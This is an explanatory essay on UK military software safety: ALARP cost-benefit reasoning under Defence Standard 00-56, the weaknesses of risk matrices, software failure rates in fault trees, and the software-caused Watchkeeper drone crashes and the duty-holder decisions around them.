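If the supplier cannot justify a deficit, managers can order more safety work, repeat part of the development, or look for protection elsewhere in the system. If none of these would reduce the deficit enough, they have to consider using the software in different circumstances.

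### One deficit closed and one accepted

Suppose a navy has ten ships with this gun, and a crew tries to fire into the forbidden arc about once in ten years on each ship. The software will have to block about 20 shots across the fleet in 20 years. Each failure would kill one sailor. The supplier claims the software fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, but has run only 300 realistic tests. All of them succeeded, which supports a claim of no more than one failure in 100 demands at 95% confidence.

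The fleet could expect 0.2 deaths over the 20 years at one failure in 100, and 0.02 at one in 1,000. At £1m per death prevented, the difference is worth £180,000. If another 2,700 simulator tests would cost £20,000, the supplier should clearly run them. If they all succeed, the supplier has closed the deficit. If one fails, it has found counter-evidence (evidence against a safety claim) and must correct the software and restart the count.

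The supplier also used a commercial compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, and does not know how its maker developed it. Engineers could check the translation independently for £400,000. However, the 3,000 tests ran on the translated program, so they would probably have exposed any compiler fault that often caused failures. If the engineers judge that a remaining fault could at most double the chance of failure, from one in 1,000 to one in 500, that would add 0.02 expected deaths, worth £20,000. Even with a factor of three, the supplier would have to spend no more than £60,000. It can therefore record its reasons and accept the deficit, but it should revisit the decision if it changes the compiler.

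Menon and colleagues wrote "out of proportion", without the "grossly" that the courts and the ministry attach to ALARP. A supplier could refuse a £40,000 compiler check under a plain reading of Menon and colleagues' wording, but not under a gross disproportion test with a factor of three.

The "at most double" figure is harder to establish, because the engineers are estimating how much harm a fault might do without knowing whether it exists, and they would need the £400,000 check to find out. The group recommended looking at problems on similar projects and consulting experts when in doubt, and thought a qualitative judgement would often be more useful than a formal calculation. Writing the judgement down at least lets an assessor challenge it.

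Greater confidence in the failure rate can also take the place of a safeguard. Suppose mechanical stops that keep the barrels out of the forbidden arc would cost £150,000 for the whole fleet. Before the extra tests, the evidence allows for a failure rate of one in 100. At that rate the stops could be worth £200,000, so the navy would have to fit them at any price up to £600,000. After the tests, the limit falls to £60,000 and the navy need not fit them. Spending £20,000 on tests has let the navy avoid spending £150,000 on stops, without changing the risk to its sailors.

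This is legitimate if the tests were realistic, because then the stops were never worth their price. But the stops would have protected the crew even if the tests were wrong. Catherine Menon returned to the subject in 2013 in *Interpreting ALARP*, written with Bloomfield and Clement, two colleagues at the safety consultancy Adelard. They note that greater confidence in an estimate does not change the risk itself, and they found no consensus on whether an ALARP decision should use the worst-case risk or the expected one. If it uses the worst case, as in the gun example, a supplier with poor evidence has to buy more safeguards. That seems the better rule for software, because it gives the supplier a reason to look for faults.

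### Why ALARP parts may not make an ALARP system

Menon and colleagues examined real safety cases from several industries and found a common argument. The authors claimed that the whole system was ALARP because they had reduced the risk from each hazard to ALARP, and they typically gave no reason why the second statement implied the first. It does not when:

- the engineers have missed a hazard;
- hazards depend on each other, or several systems can fail from the same cause, so that adding up separate risks gives the wrong total;
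- a measure against one hazard makes another worse, as when protection against fire on a submarine increases the risk of drowning;
- one measure would help with several hazards, but its cost looks excessive against each of them alone;
- several hazards rely on the same limited resource, such as an operator's attention, and occur at once.

They also give a mathematical version of ALARP, which makes the mistake easier to see. Let R be the total risk of a design and C its cost. With the signs rearranged so that every quantity is positive, design p is ALARP if there is no other design q with a lower total risk for which either

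C(q) < C(p), or (R(p) − R(q)) / (C(q) − C(p)) > k

Here k is the threshold for gross disproportion, expressed as risk reduction per extra pound. The present design is not ALARP if a safer design is cheaper, or reduces risk enough to justify its extra cost under this threshold. The comparison is between whole designs, because checking one hazard at a time would miss a design that reduces the risk from several hazards together.

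Suppose three suppliers provide software for the same warship, and a single £60,000 tool for finding faults in code would prevent £10,000 worth of harm in each program. With a disproportion factor of three, no supplier has to pay more than £30,000, so each can correctly refuse the tool. For the whole ship, the benefit is £30,000 and the limit is £90,000, which is more than the tool's price. The ship's software is therefore not ALARP without the tool, although each supplier can validly argue that its own part is.

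Separate responsibilities can also lead one team to reduce its own risk by increasing another's. Menon and colleagues describe a military system with one team responsible for training and another for operations. Realistic training, including exercises in the dark, is more dangerous than training in daylight, but it makes operations safer by preparing people for unfamiliar manoeuvres. If the training team has to show that its own risk is ALARP, it has a reason to train only in daylight. The overall risk to the same people may then rise, and neither team is responsible for noticing the increase.

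Issue 4 did not permit this mistake, because it required the supplier to evaluate the risk from the whole system as well as from each hazard. But buyers of complex military systems commonly require a separate ALARP claim from each subsystem's supplier. Someone with authority over all the subsystems must then examine how they interact, and needs enough information from the suppliers to do so.

An upgrade may increase risk for a month but reduce it for the next 20 years, so a team that looked only at that month might wrongly reject it. Even a correct ALARP decision may not settle who bears the remaining risk, because two designs can both be ALARP while exposing different groups of people. Menon and colleagues suggest either giving every group a similar improvement or concentrating on the group in most danger, but the law does not require a firm to search for alternatives with the same total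 risk.

### The 2023 edition and the return of 00-55

In October 2023 the Ministry of Defence published Part 1 Issue 8 of the standard, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), under the number 00-056. It changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall" to avoid disputes over what a contract obliged a supplier to do. Suppliers still choose their own methods and justify them in the safety case. Where they cannot quantify the likelihood of a failure, they must estimate it qualitatively.

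Only an accountable person, whom the ministry appoints for each system, can now judge whether a risk is ALARP and tolerable. Suppliers must still reduce the risks under their control and provide the evidence. Leaving the judgement to the accountable person is sensible, since the supplier of one subsystem rarely knows enough about the others.

The definition of ALARP also changed. Issue 8 uses HSE's wording, which weighs a risk against the "trouble, time and money" needed to control it and does not mention lost capability. The practical effect may be small, because DE&S's 2013 guidance treated the consequences of withdrawing equipment as part of "time and trouble". A duty holder could therefore reach the same decision under either definition, but the new one does not make clear that military need can be considered.

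The Ministry of Defence has also revived 00-55 as a standard for "programmable elements", meaning software and programmable hardware. According to a ministry summary, it complements 00-56, but suppliers can use it alone after showing that they have met equivalent safety standards. It uses the idea of design integrity, the extent to which a design is free from flaws that could contribute to a hazard. Its principles resemble those in the York guidance. Requirements must address the software's contribution to hazards and keep their intent as engineers break them into smaller ones. Confidence must match the software's contribution to the system's risk. A further principle covers software that adapts its behaviour.

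In the guidance volume, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, Part 2 Issue 6 (2023), the Ministry of Defence admits that systems dependent on software have "consistently challenged" its projects. It now encourages suppliers to start from a civil standard, such as IEC 61508, and identify what that standard leaves out for military use, which the ministry calls a Military Delta. A supplier might fill this gap with more demanding tests, more independent review, a higher integrity level or a backup that works differently. A supplier using IEC 61508 also has to write a safety case, which that standard does not require.

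### Whether freedom of method was worth it

The best argument for letting suppliers choose their methods is that software risk depends on where the software is used. A compiler that poses little danger when used for a heavily tested gun interlock might be a serious concern when used for a flight control system that can't be tested as thoroughly. A fixed list of methods would impose the same requirements on both. A supplier who has to argue from the hazards of each system can spend its money on the doubts that matter most.

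The same flexibility makes decisions hard to predict. The conference paper *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4* calls the sufficiency of evidence one of the most subtle questions in building a safety argument. Two competent assessors may disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient, and a supplier may not learn which judgement will apply until it has spent most of its budget. Hamilton expected both suppliers and officials to need new skills in developing and justifying safety claims. The trouble with the Chinook's software, and the ministry's decision to commission guidance from York, suggest that those skills were scarce.

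Starting from a civil standard is a reasonable compromise. Suppliers can reuse work they have done for other customers and concentrate their arguments on what is unusual about the military system. They still have considerable paperwork, because they must go through 00-56 clause by clause when bidding and explain each departure from it. The compromise also brings back the weakness of process standards, since nobody has shown that the methods for each SIL achieve its failure rate. If assessors treat compliance with the civil standard as sufficient and examine only the Military Delta, they will not check whether the methods achieve those rates.

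Suppliers get the least help from existing standards when they use machine learning. In Issue 8, the Ministry of Defence accepts that engineers may be unable to trace a safety requirement into a learned component, because there may be no specific code that implements it. The supplier must then provide an alternative argument, but the ministry does not specify what would make it good enough.

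## Risk matrices when probability is a matter of judgement

Suppliers to the Ministry of Defence (MOD) may estimate the likelihood of a failure qualitatively when they cannot quantify it. Project teams usually use a risk matrix to turn that estimate into a decision. The matrix is a table that combines a severity category with a likelihood category to give a risk class, which determines how much scrutiny the risk gets and who must accept it. For a software hazard, the likelihood category may be based on little more than an engineer's opinion, and a modest change in that opinion can change the class.

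MOD's *Risk Estimation* (2021), a procedure for equipment projects, includes the example grid below. The same grid was in the 1996 issue of 00-56, so the ministry has kept it longer than the software processes it stopped prescribing in 2004.

| Expected occurrence over the life of all the equipment | Catastrophic: multiple deaths | Critical: one death or several severe injuries | Marginal: one severe injury or several minor ones | Negligible: at most one minor injury |
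|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: continually | A | A | A | B |
| Probable: often | A | A | B | C |
| Occasional: several times | A | B | C | C |
| Remote: some times | B | C | C | D |
| Improbable: unlikely, but possible exceptionally | C | C | D | D |
| Incredible: extremely unlikely to happen at all | C | D | D | D |

Each project's safety committee agrees its own definitions and may attach numbers to the likelihoods. Analysts then place each possible accident in a row and a column and read off the risk class. Without numbers, they have little basis for choosing between "several times" and "some times".

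### One hazard judged one row apart

Suppose a fleet of helicopters will fly 300,000 hours over 25 years. Engineers discover that a rare combination of inputs could make the flight-control software push the nose down near the ground, killing the crew of three. This has never happened, and nobody has a failure rate for it. The severity is Catastrophic. For probability, the committee classes three or more accidents over the fleet's life as Occasional, and between one and three as Remote.

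One engineer judges that the fault will cause a crash about once in 60,000 hours, or five times over the fleet's life. That likelihood is Occasional, so the risk is in class A. A colleague thinks once in 150,000 hours is more realistic, which gives two crashes. That likelihood is Remote, so the risk is in class B.

A class A risk is intolerable unless there are exceptional reasons for the activity. The project must have the assessment independently reviewed. If it cannot reduce the risk, someone at two-star level (a major general or equivalent) in the front-line command must agree to accept it. A class B risk is undesirable, and the project may accept it only if reducing it further is impracticable. The project must justify it as ALARP and get the agreement of the command's authority for the equipment. The helicopters can then fly, with continuous monitoring and an active programme to reduce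 the risk at the first opportunity. A class C risk also needs an ALARP justification, but improvements can wait until resources permit. Class D risks go through normal project reviews.

The two engineers' estimates differ by a factor of only 2.5, and testing is unlikely to settle which row is right. The boundary between the rows is one crash in 100,000 hours. Under the zero-failure bound, the fleet would have to fly 300,000 hours, its entire flying life, without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. MOD expects the bands to be wide enough for most estimates to fall in the right one, and asks for sensitivity analysis where the inputs are doubtful. Here that analysis would show only that the class is uncertain.

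People also have a reason to choose the lower row. MOD's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a page in its safety toolkit, warns that experts who know the matrix's layout may lean, consciously or not, towards estimates that attract less management scrutiny. They can get the same result by "accident splitting". If the engineers list 2.5 expected crashes on take-off and 2.5 on landing as separate accidents, each is in class B, although the helicopters are no safer. A committee could also move the boundary. An older procedure, MOD's *SMP07* (2007), says that projects should resist the temptation to change a criterion they have failed to meet.

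The two engineers would get the same risk rating from the matrix in Issue 8 of MOD's *RA 1210*, the military aviation rule on risk to life (now at Issue 10). That matrix has four rows and four columns, the maximum size recommended by the Nimrod Review into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft in 2006. Its Remote row covers anything likely to occur at least once in ten years. An estimate of five crashes in 25 years gives an 86% chance of at least one in ten years, and an estimate of two gives a 55% chance. Both engineers would therefore choose Remote and rate the risk High.

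### Four ways to give software a probability

Analysts often estimate the likelihood of an accident with a fault tree, a diagram that shows how component failures can combine to cause a system failure. They need a figure for every component, including the software. If they have no measured rate for the software, they can assume that it never fails or that it always fails, use the target for its safety integrity level (SIL), or ask experts to judge.

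The choice affects which part they try to improve. The table below shows each option applied to Ashmore's example, where the system fails if part C fails or if software A and its backup B both fail. C fails one time in 100,000, and B fails one time in 100.

| Figure entered for software A | A and B fail together | Whole system fails | Share of failures due to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practically zero | Practically never | 1 in 100,000 | Nearly 100% |
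| Certain failure | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| SIL 3 figure of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 50% |
| Expert judgement of 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,000 | 9% |

If the software's failure probability is put near zero, as in Ashmore's 10⁻³¹, C appears to be the only part worth improving. If the software really fails one time in 100, making C ten times more reliable would reduce the system's failures by only 8%. The same improvement to B would reduce them by 82%.

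Ashmore notes that assuming the software is certain to fail causes similar trouble, though it looks safer. If the software actually fails one time in 10,000, the percentages swap, so that improving B tenfold removes 8% of failures and improving C tenfold removes 82%. An analyst who assumed certain failure would still spend the money on B.

MOD's advice on pessimism is inconsistent. MOD's *Defence Code of Practice (DCOP) 105 Safety Risk Management* (2026), which covers munitions, recommends worst-case assumptions when information is missing or inadequate. *Risk Estimation* tells projects not to use unrealistic worst cases, because undue pessimism misdirects resources, though it also calls for precaution where uncertainty is significant. Assuming that software is certain to fail is useful for checking whether a system could survive losing it, but not for dividing a budget or ranking software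 hazards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that a factor with the same value for every risk has no effect on their order.

Using the SIL target as the software's failure rate at least produces a moderate number. According to MOD (2018), some standards set a "claim limit" for each SIL, the lowest rate of systematic failure that a developer may claim for software built to that level. But a claim limit doesn't estimate how often the software will actually fail. The calculation can also be circular, because engineers derive the SIL from a tolerable accident rate. If they then put the SIL's failure rate into the fault tree, the result will be a tolerable accident rate, however bad the software is.

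MOD allows expert judgement if the project uses it cautiously, records it and exposes it to expert scrutiny. A range is more useful than a single figure. If the experts can say only that A fails between one time in 100 and one time in 10,000, C's share of the failures could be anywhere from 9% to 91%. The analyst does not yet know which part to improve, and should probably spend money on testing the software next. If A acts on demand, about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would support the figure of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

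### Cox's results

Even with accurate inputs, a matrix loses information. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that if someone picks two hazards at random, a typical matrix will often fail to show which is worse, and may give a clear and correct answer for fewer than one pair in ten. One cause is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. MOD acknowledges that when each band covers a factor of ten, risks within one cell can differ by a factor of 100.

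A cell covering 2 to 20 deaths per accident, and 0.1 to 1 accident over the equipment's life, contains risks from 0.2 to 20 expected deaths, which is a large range for ALARP. With a value of £1m per death prevented and a disproportion factor of three, the most the ministry would have to pay to remove the risk ranges from £600,000 to £60m.

A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example from Cox, based on an American military standard, in which one fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the ten-pound spill gets the higher risk rating, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

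Wrong rankings are most common when severe accidents are rare and mild ones frequent. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains that this pattern is common because people have already worked to make the worst accidents rare. Cox showed the effect with a table that has only two bands on each axis. Suppose that up to five deaths per accident counts as low severity, and up to five accidents as low frequency. A hazard that is low on both is rated Low, one that is high on both is rated High, and any other is rated Medium. Suppose also that the number of accidents for each hazard is 7.5 minus the number of deaths per accident.

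| Deaths in each accident | Accidents over the equipment's life | Expected deaths | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 | Medium |
| 4 | 3.5 | 14 | Low |
| 7 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Medium |

Every Low hazard of this kind is expected to cause at least 12.5 deaths, which is more than any Medium one. A manager who always dealt with Medium hazards before Low ones would get the order wrong every time, compared with half the time for a coin toss. This is what Cox meant by calling such matrices "worse than useless".

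Cox also worked out what a consistent matrix would look like. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains the reasoning. At a minimum, every risk in the top class should be larger than every risk in the bottom class. On a graph of frequency against severity, risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve. If a top-class cell shared an edge with a bottom-class cell, the curve through the middle of that edge would have part of the bottom-class cell above it and part of the top-class cell below it. Some bottom-class risks would then be larger than some top-class ones, so the two classes must not share an edge. MOD's matrix meets this condition, because no A is next to a D.

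Cox adds two more conditions. A small increase in both frequency and severity should not take a risk straight from the bottom class to the top, and equal risks should get the same rating, at least at the extremes. A matrix that meets all three conditions must put its entire lowest-frequency row and lowest-severity column in the bottom class, so an improbable catastrophe would get the same rating as an improbable minor injury. RA 1210 rates the catastrophe Medium, which breaks Cox's conditions but means that a more senior duty holder has to own the risk. That seems sensible for a safety regulator, since many people regard one accident that kills 50 as worse than 50 accidents that kill one.

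Risk matrices may do less damage in practice than the theory suggests. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), and the largest risk in the low class was 1,000 times the smallest. Yet the matrix ranked the observed low and medium risks correctly. They got wrong rankings only when they added points generated from a curve fitted to the real data. Twelve infections are not much evidence, but the result makes sense because the matrix used bands that widened by a factor of ten, as MOD's numerical matrices typically do, and with such bands mistakes occur mainly between neighbouring classes.

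### When a matrix can support an ALARP decision

The best argument for matrices is that engineers need a starting point. MOD recommends them early in a project as a coarse sift, so that specialists spend their time on the most significant hazards, and later to decide which managers need to see each hazard. This use requires only that the matrix separate large risks from small ones. Ranking risks wrongly within the middle classes does limited harm if analysts then examine the important hazards in detail.

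MOD also values matrices because it considers them easy for non-specialists to understand, but the evidence for that is mixed. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which matrices were not always better than text for presenting risk information. A committee may still benefit from arguing about which row a software fault belongs in, if someone records the arguments as well as the letter it assigns.

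A risk's class letter does not show whether the risk is ALARP, as DE&S's *System Safety Risk Management* (2019) and RA 1210 both state explicitly. Suppose the second engineer is right about the helicopters, and a £5m alarm would cut the expected crashes from two to one. It would save three lives, so with a factor of three the ministry must fit it at any price up to £9m. But the risk would still be in class B, so a project team that judged safeguards by whether they changed the class would see no reason to buy the alarm.

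A matrix also rates each fault separately, so it doesn't show the total risk. Ten faults that are each expected to cause half a crash over the fleet's life would all be rated Improbable and fall in class C. Together they would be expected to cause five crashes, which was enough to put a single fault in class A.

DE&S requires quantitative assessment for high-risk systems, for systems too complex to assess adequately by engineering judgement, for comparisons with numerical targets, and for comparing the costs and benefits of safeguards. Much military software meets at least one of these conditions, but there may not be enough evidence to quantify its risk.

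A range of probabilities may be enough to decide whether a safeguard is required. Suppose that a mechanical limiter would prevent the helicopters' sudden dive and remove nearly all of the risk. On the first engineer's estimate, it would save 15 lives and the ministry would have to pay up to £45m for it. On the second engineer's estimate, it would save six and the limit would be £18m. If the limiter costs £10m, the ministry must fit it on either estimate, so the committee doesn't need to agree on a row of the matrix. At £60m, the cost is grossly disproportionate on either estimate, though the ministry would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was tolerable. At £30m, the answer depends on which engineer is right. Since the law puts the burden of proof on whoever declines a safeguard, the ministry would need better evidence about the software before it could refuse.

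## The Watchkeeper drone losses and the military duty holder

In British military aviation, a duty holder decides whether to accept a risk, however a matrix rates it. The duty holder is a named officer who answers personally for the risk to life from the flying under their command. Watchkeeper, an Army surveillance drone that took off, flew and landed under software control, shows how hard the job is when nobody fully understands the software. At least five crashed between October 2014 and June 2018. Two of them, a year apart, dived into the runway because their software had registered a landing while they were still in the air.

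### Three levels of duty holder

The duty holder system was prompted by the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard that destroyed it. Responsibility for airworthiness had also spread across so many people and committees that it was hard to say who held it. MOD responded by making named individuals responsible and setting up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA).

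The military has three levels of duty holder. A delivery duty holder, typically the commander of a station or brigade, oversees the flying. An operating duty holder commands the wider force, and the senior duty holder is usually the head of the service. Each must be satisfied that the risk to life is ALARP and tolerable. A duty holder who cannot achieve that with the money and powers available must refer the risk upwards or stop the activity.

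The system still has these levels in 2026. Issue 9 of *Regulatory Article 1210* (RA 1210) tells duty holders to weight their decisions in favour of safety, with a greater disproportion factor for higher risks. Once a risk is ALARP, they weigh the remaining risk against the expected benefit of the flying. Because a drone's remote pilots are not on board, the rule groups them with ground crew. All of a drone's risk to life therefore falls on people on the ground or in other aircraft.

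When a contractor flies a military aircraft, the equivalent of the duty holder is an accountable manager in the company. Thales, Watchkeeper's main contractor, tested the drone at West Wales Airport under permits from the MOD's type airworthiness authority, the official responsible for the safety of the design. The Army flew its Watchkeepers from Boscombe Down in Wiltshire under its own duty holders, so two organisations with separate chains of responsibility each built up knowledge about the same software.

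### A SIL 3 rating and "Limited Assurance"

Thales won the Watchkeeper contract in 2005. The Israeli company Elbit Systems designed the aircraft, a derivative of its Hermes 450 drone. It was 6.5 metres long, with a wingspan of 11 metres and a maximum weight of 500 kg. A crew in a ground station gave it instructions, but only the onboard computer could move the control surfaces.

That computer's software had a safety integrity level (SIL) of 3, the second-highest grade, according to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016). Assessors judged the ground computer that checked the crew's commands to be equivalent to SIL 2. The aircraft's computer accepted only commands that it recognised as valid, to stop faults in the lower-grade computer from reaching the controls.

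For software in continuous control, SIL 3 means less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours. Watchkeeper WK006 had flown 82 hours before the flight on which it crashed. Test flights could not have shown that the software met that target, so the rating described how carefully the developers had worked.

The Army had hoped to start using Watchkeeper by June 2010, but it was late, partly because the requirements for certifying the software were stricter than expected. In September 2013 the MAA issued a statement that gave the design only "Limited Assurance". At first it gave no assurance for the complex electronic hardware, meaning chips with programmed logic that can contain design faults as software can. The MAA asked for the risk to be explained to the duty holder. The panel that investigated WK006 later summarised the statement as confirming Watchkeeper's airworthiness, which makes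 it sound firmer than it was.

The aircraft received its release to service, the document that authorises service flying and sets its limits, on 28 February 2014. At that point there were still open concerns about independence and about how much the safety argument relied on evidence of process. Each concern made the other worse, because independent checking is one of the few ways to find out whether a good process has produced a safe program.

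Passing the doubt to a duty holder was reasonable in principle, because the regulator could not remove it and the Army wanted the aircraft for Afghanistan, where it was deployed that August. But "Limited Assurance" describes the evidence, and an officer cannot tell from it whether to expect a crash every thousand hours or every ten million, or in which conditions. The officer can respond sensibly only if somebody sets limits on flying to account for the missing evidence, such as which weather to avoid and where people must not stand.

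### The first false landing

An aircraft that lands itself must detect when it is on the ground. Once Watchkeeper had touched down, its computer moved the tail surfaces to push the nose wheel onto the runway for steering. The same movement in the air would put the aircraft into a dive.

The Hermes 450 and a prototype Watchkeeper each had a mechanical switch on the main wheels to detect the ground. Thales told the WK006 panel that some of these switches had failed on the Hermes, and that they were more likely to be damaged on the rough strips where Watchkeeper had to operate. The designers replaced the switch with software that inferred a landing from the aircraft's motion. A separate switch on the nose wheel still stopped the laser and radar from operating on the ground, but the flight computer did not use it to detect a landing.

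The software checked for a touchdown only during a short period, which the designers called a window. The window normally opened when two laser altimeters under the fuselage measured a height of less than one metre. The crew could select "master override", which made the aircraft land regardless of automatic warnings. If they had done so and the altimeters then failed or disagreed near the runway, the window opened at 20 metres.

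On 16 October 2014, Watchkeeper WK031, operated by a civilian crew, was approaching West Wales Airport. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* reports that the aircraft pitched into the ground after mistakenly registering a landing. The altimeters had given false readings, probably because of reflections from a wet runway, and the window for registering a landing opened at 20 metres. A gust then produced a movement that the software treated as a touchdown.

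The panel investigating that crash was worried enough about the software to issue safety advice before finishing its report, and the head of the MAA sent the advice out on 10 February 2015. MOD's project team for unmanned aircraft decided that the problem concerned military capability and did not increase the risk to life. It reasoned that an aircraft with this fault would probably crash on the runway, and that the same weather was unlikely to recur.

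In June 2015 Thales described several possible changes, including modifying the altimeters, changing how the software detected a landing under master override, and fitting a physical switch. None was simple, and the work stalled while the project team waited for the crash report and Thales waited for the project team. The report, *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016), did not come out until August 2016, nine months after WK006 had crashed.

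### A landing registered at 325 feet

An Army crew launched WK006 in fog from Boscombe Down on 2 November 2015 to give two newly qualified operators practice. Visibility was 150 metres at take-off and 200 metres on the aircraft's return. The radar equipment that normally guides the landing had stopped working, so the aircraft relied on GPS.

Its landing sequence began at the "connect point", the last waypoint before the approach, about 110 metres above the ground. The computer switched on the laser altimeters there and used their readings immediately. The manufacturer gave their effective range as 1 to 50 metres, so they could not reliably measure the distance to the ground from that height. The lasers instead reflected off cloud just beneath the aircraft and gave heights of less than a metre, which opened the window.

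To register a touchdown, the software then needed this condition to hold for a tenth of a second:

acceleration value − pitch rate > 7

The acceleration is in metres per second squared and is zero in steady flight. The pitch rate is in degrees per second and is negative when the nose is dropping. In a real landing, the wheels hit the runway and make the acceleration positive, while the nose comes down and makes the pitch rate negative. Subtracting a negative pitch rate adds to the total, so both effects raise it towards seven.

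A sharp dive could pass the same test. WK006 was above its planned approach path at the connect point, so it pitched down at up to 12 degrees per second to reach the path. Pitching down made the acceleration value negative, but not enough to cancel the effect of the pitch rate. An acceleration value of −4, for example, would have given −4 − (−12) = 8.

On the first approach, the window opened but the software did not register a touchdown; on the second, it registered one. The aircraft abandoned both landings because the software allowed it only 2.8 seconds from the first valid low reading to reach its landing roll. The crew saw a message that the landing had timed out, and selected master override so that the aircraft would not abort again on the third approach.

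| Seconds after the connect point | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 362 feet | The altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 metres, which opens the window |
| 1.2 | Above 325 feet | The software registers a touchdown, then a bounce |
| 2.8 | Above 325 feet | The time limit expires, but master override prevents an abort |
| 3.5 | 325 feet | The software records the aircraft as on the ground |
| 39.5 | 136 feet | The software rejects both altimeters because their readings are inconsistent |
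| 60.3 | 23 feet | The aircraft starts to level out, and the software moves straight to its post-landing actions |
| 62.0 | Runway | The aircraft hits the ground 35 degrees nose down |

The fifth row shows that the software came close to catching the mistake. It could compare the altimeters' readings with GPS height, and it rejected the altimeters when it did. But it made that comparison only later in the approach, after it had registered a landing based on their readings, and rejecting the altimeters did not cancel that landing.

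The panel identified three causal factors: the use of the laser height at the connect point to open the window, the cloud at that point, and the flawed software logic. The software met its functional specification, but the specification allowed a landing at 325 feet, so better coding or more tests against it would not have prevented the crash. In the York guidance's terms, the requirements were not valid, and the SIL 3 rating did not guarantee that they would be.

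### The missing cloud limits

The crew had checked the release to service for weather limits that morning and found none on cloud or visibility during landing. The flight reference cards and the electronic manual, which described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft, had none either. The cards also included a procedure for landing in low cloud. The panel counted crews' routine use of this procedure as one of 11 contributory factors.

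The procedure removed a safeguard by telling crews to select an override that suppressed false warnings of being too close to the ground. Without the override, false altimeter readings would have triggered these warnings and made the aircraft abort each approach. (The controls for this override and a similar one were swapped, which was a known problem.) The crew followed official advice in selecting the first override, but they chose to use master override, which then removed the time limit. The panel thought this choice premature, because WK006 had taken off with about 14 hours of fuel and had been flying for less than five.

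Since 2013, Thales had restricted landings at West Wales when there was cloud at the connect point. It did so for reasons unrelated to the landing logic, but the restriction would have kept WK006 from attempting any of its three approaches. Nobody told the type airworthiness authority or the Army crews at Boscombe Down about it. The panel found that the flight complied with the weather rules available to the crew, but because those rules lacked this restriction, compliance is weak evidence that the flight was safe.

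Such limits define what developers of automated cars call an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. A ban on landing in cloud would have been easy to introduce because it required no new code or measured failure rate, although the Army would have lost some training flights and perhaps some military usefulness. Richard Garwood, then head of the Defence Safety Authority, doubted that the same failure to understand and pass on weather limits could have happened with a crewed aircraft.

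### Risk to life and risk to the aircraft

The project team had a case for treating the fault as a matter of capability, because nobody was on board and the computer did not begin its post-landing actions until the aircraft was about to level out over the runway. WK006 hit the runway on the centreline, just over 100 metres short of its planned touchdown point, and hurt nobody.

Suppose the fault would destroy one aircraft a year for 20 years, and that one crash in 1,000 would kill somebody. The expected number of deaths is 0.02. At £1m for each death prevented and a disproportion factor of three, ALARP would require the ministry to spend up to £60,000 on a correction. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) valued WK006 at £1m, so the ministry would lose £20m of aircraft over the same period. A £2m correction would be grossly disproportionate to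 the risk to life, but would still prevent losses worth ten times its cost.

Given those figures, the team could have been right that the risk to life was ALARP and still wrong to leave the software unchanged. Having called the fault a capability problem, the team should have judged it by its effect on the fleet, which was serious enough that the fault needed correcting.

The figure of one in 1,000 is the weak point. If one crash in 20 killed somebody, the expected toll over the 20 years would be one death, and ALARP would require spending up to £3m. The ministry would then have to buy the £2m correction to protect people as well as aircraft. The chance of a death depends on whether the runway would be clear, and the evidence for that was poor. The safety case assumed that observers would keep people away from the landing site, but the panel thought this assumption might not be valid. The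 aircraft's documents did not clearly define the area people should stay out of during a landing.

Fog made that assumption weaker still. After the crash, the ground team could not see well enough to tell air traffic control exactly where the aircraft was, so they could hardly have been relied on to spot a person on the runway. The cloud that triggered the fault also impaired the precaution meant to make it harmless, so the fault and the precaution were not independent.

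Garwood accepted that the risk to life was probably low, but called it "an unusual judgement" to treat the panel's safety advice as a capability issue. He also said the operating duty holder should have weighed the two kinds of risk. The project team had in effect already made that decision by classifying the advice as it did.

### What the duty holder could have known

In 2015 the operating duty holder was the commander of Joint Helicopter Command, and the delivery duty holder was in the Army's 1st Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Brigade. Both had some warning. The delivery duty holder's risk board met on 24 November 2014, five weeks after the first crash. The project team advised the operating duty holder on 25 and 26 February 2015, about two weeks after the safety advice came out. By then it was possible to know that a Watchkeeper had registered a landing while still in the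 air and then dived, that master override removed protections against this, and that nobody had changed the software.

The duty holders had much less chance of knowing that cloud could cause the same thing. Nobody had told them about the restriction at West Wales, and the detailed description of the landing logic belonged to Elbit. Even the accident panel could read it only under the supervision of Thales and its joint company with Elbit. According to Garwood, the panel never understood the system well enough to say whether other conditions might trigger a false landing. The panel had nine months and the manufacturers' help, so an Army officer with a brigade to run could not have found this out either.

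The project team's independent safety adviser should have helped to close this gap. The adviser gave a view on the first crash in November 2014, but the team had no active adviser from the end of January until May 2015. The safety advice, the briefing of the operating duty holder, the Army's return to flying on 18 March and the main meeting on what to do about the advice all happened during those months.

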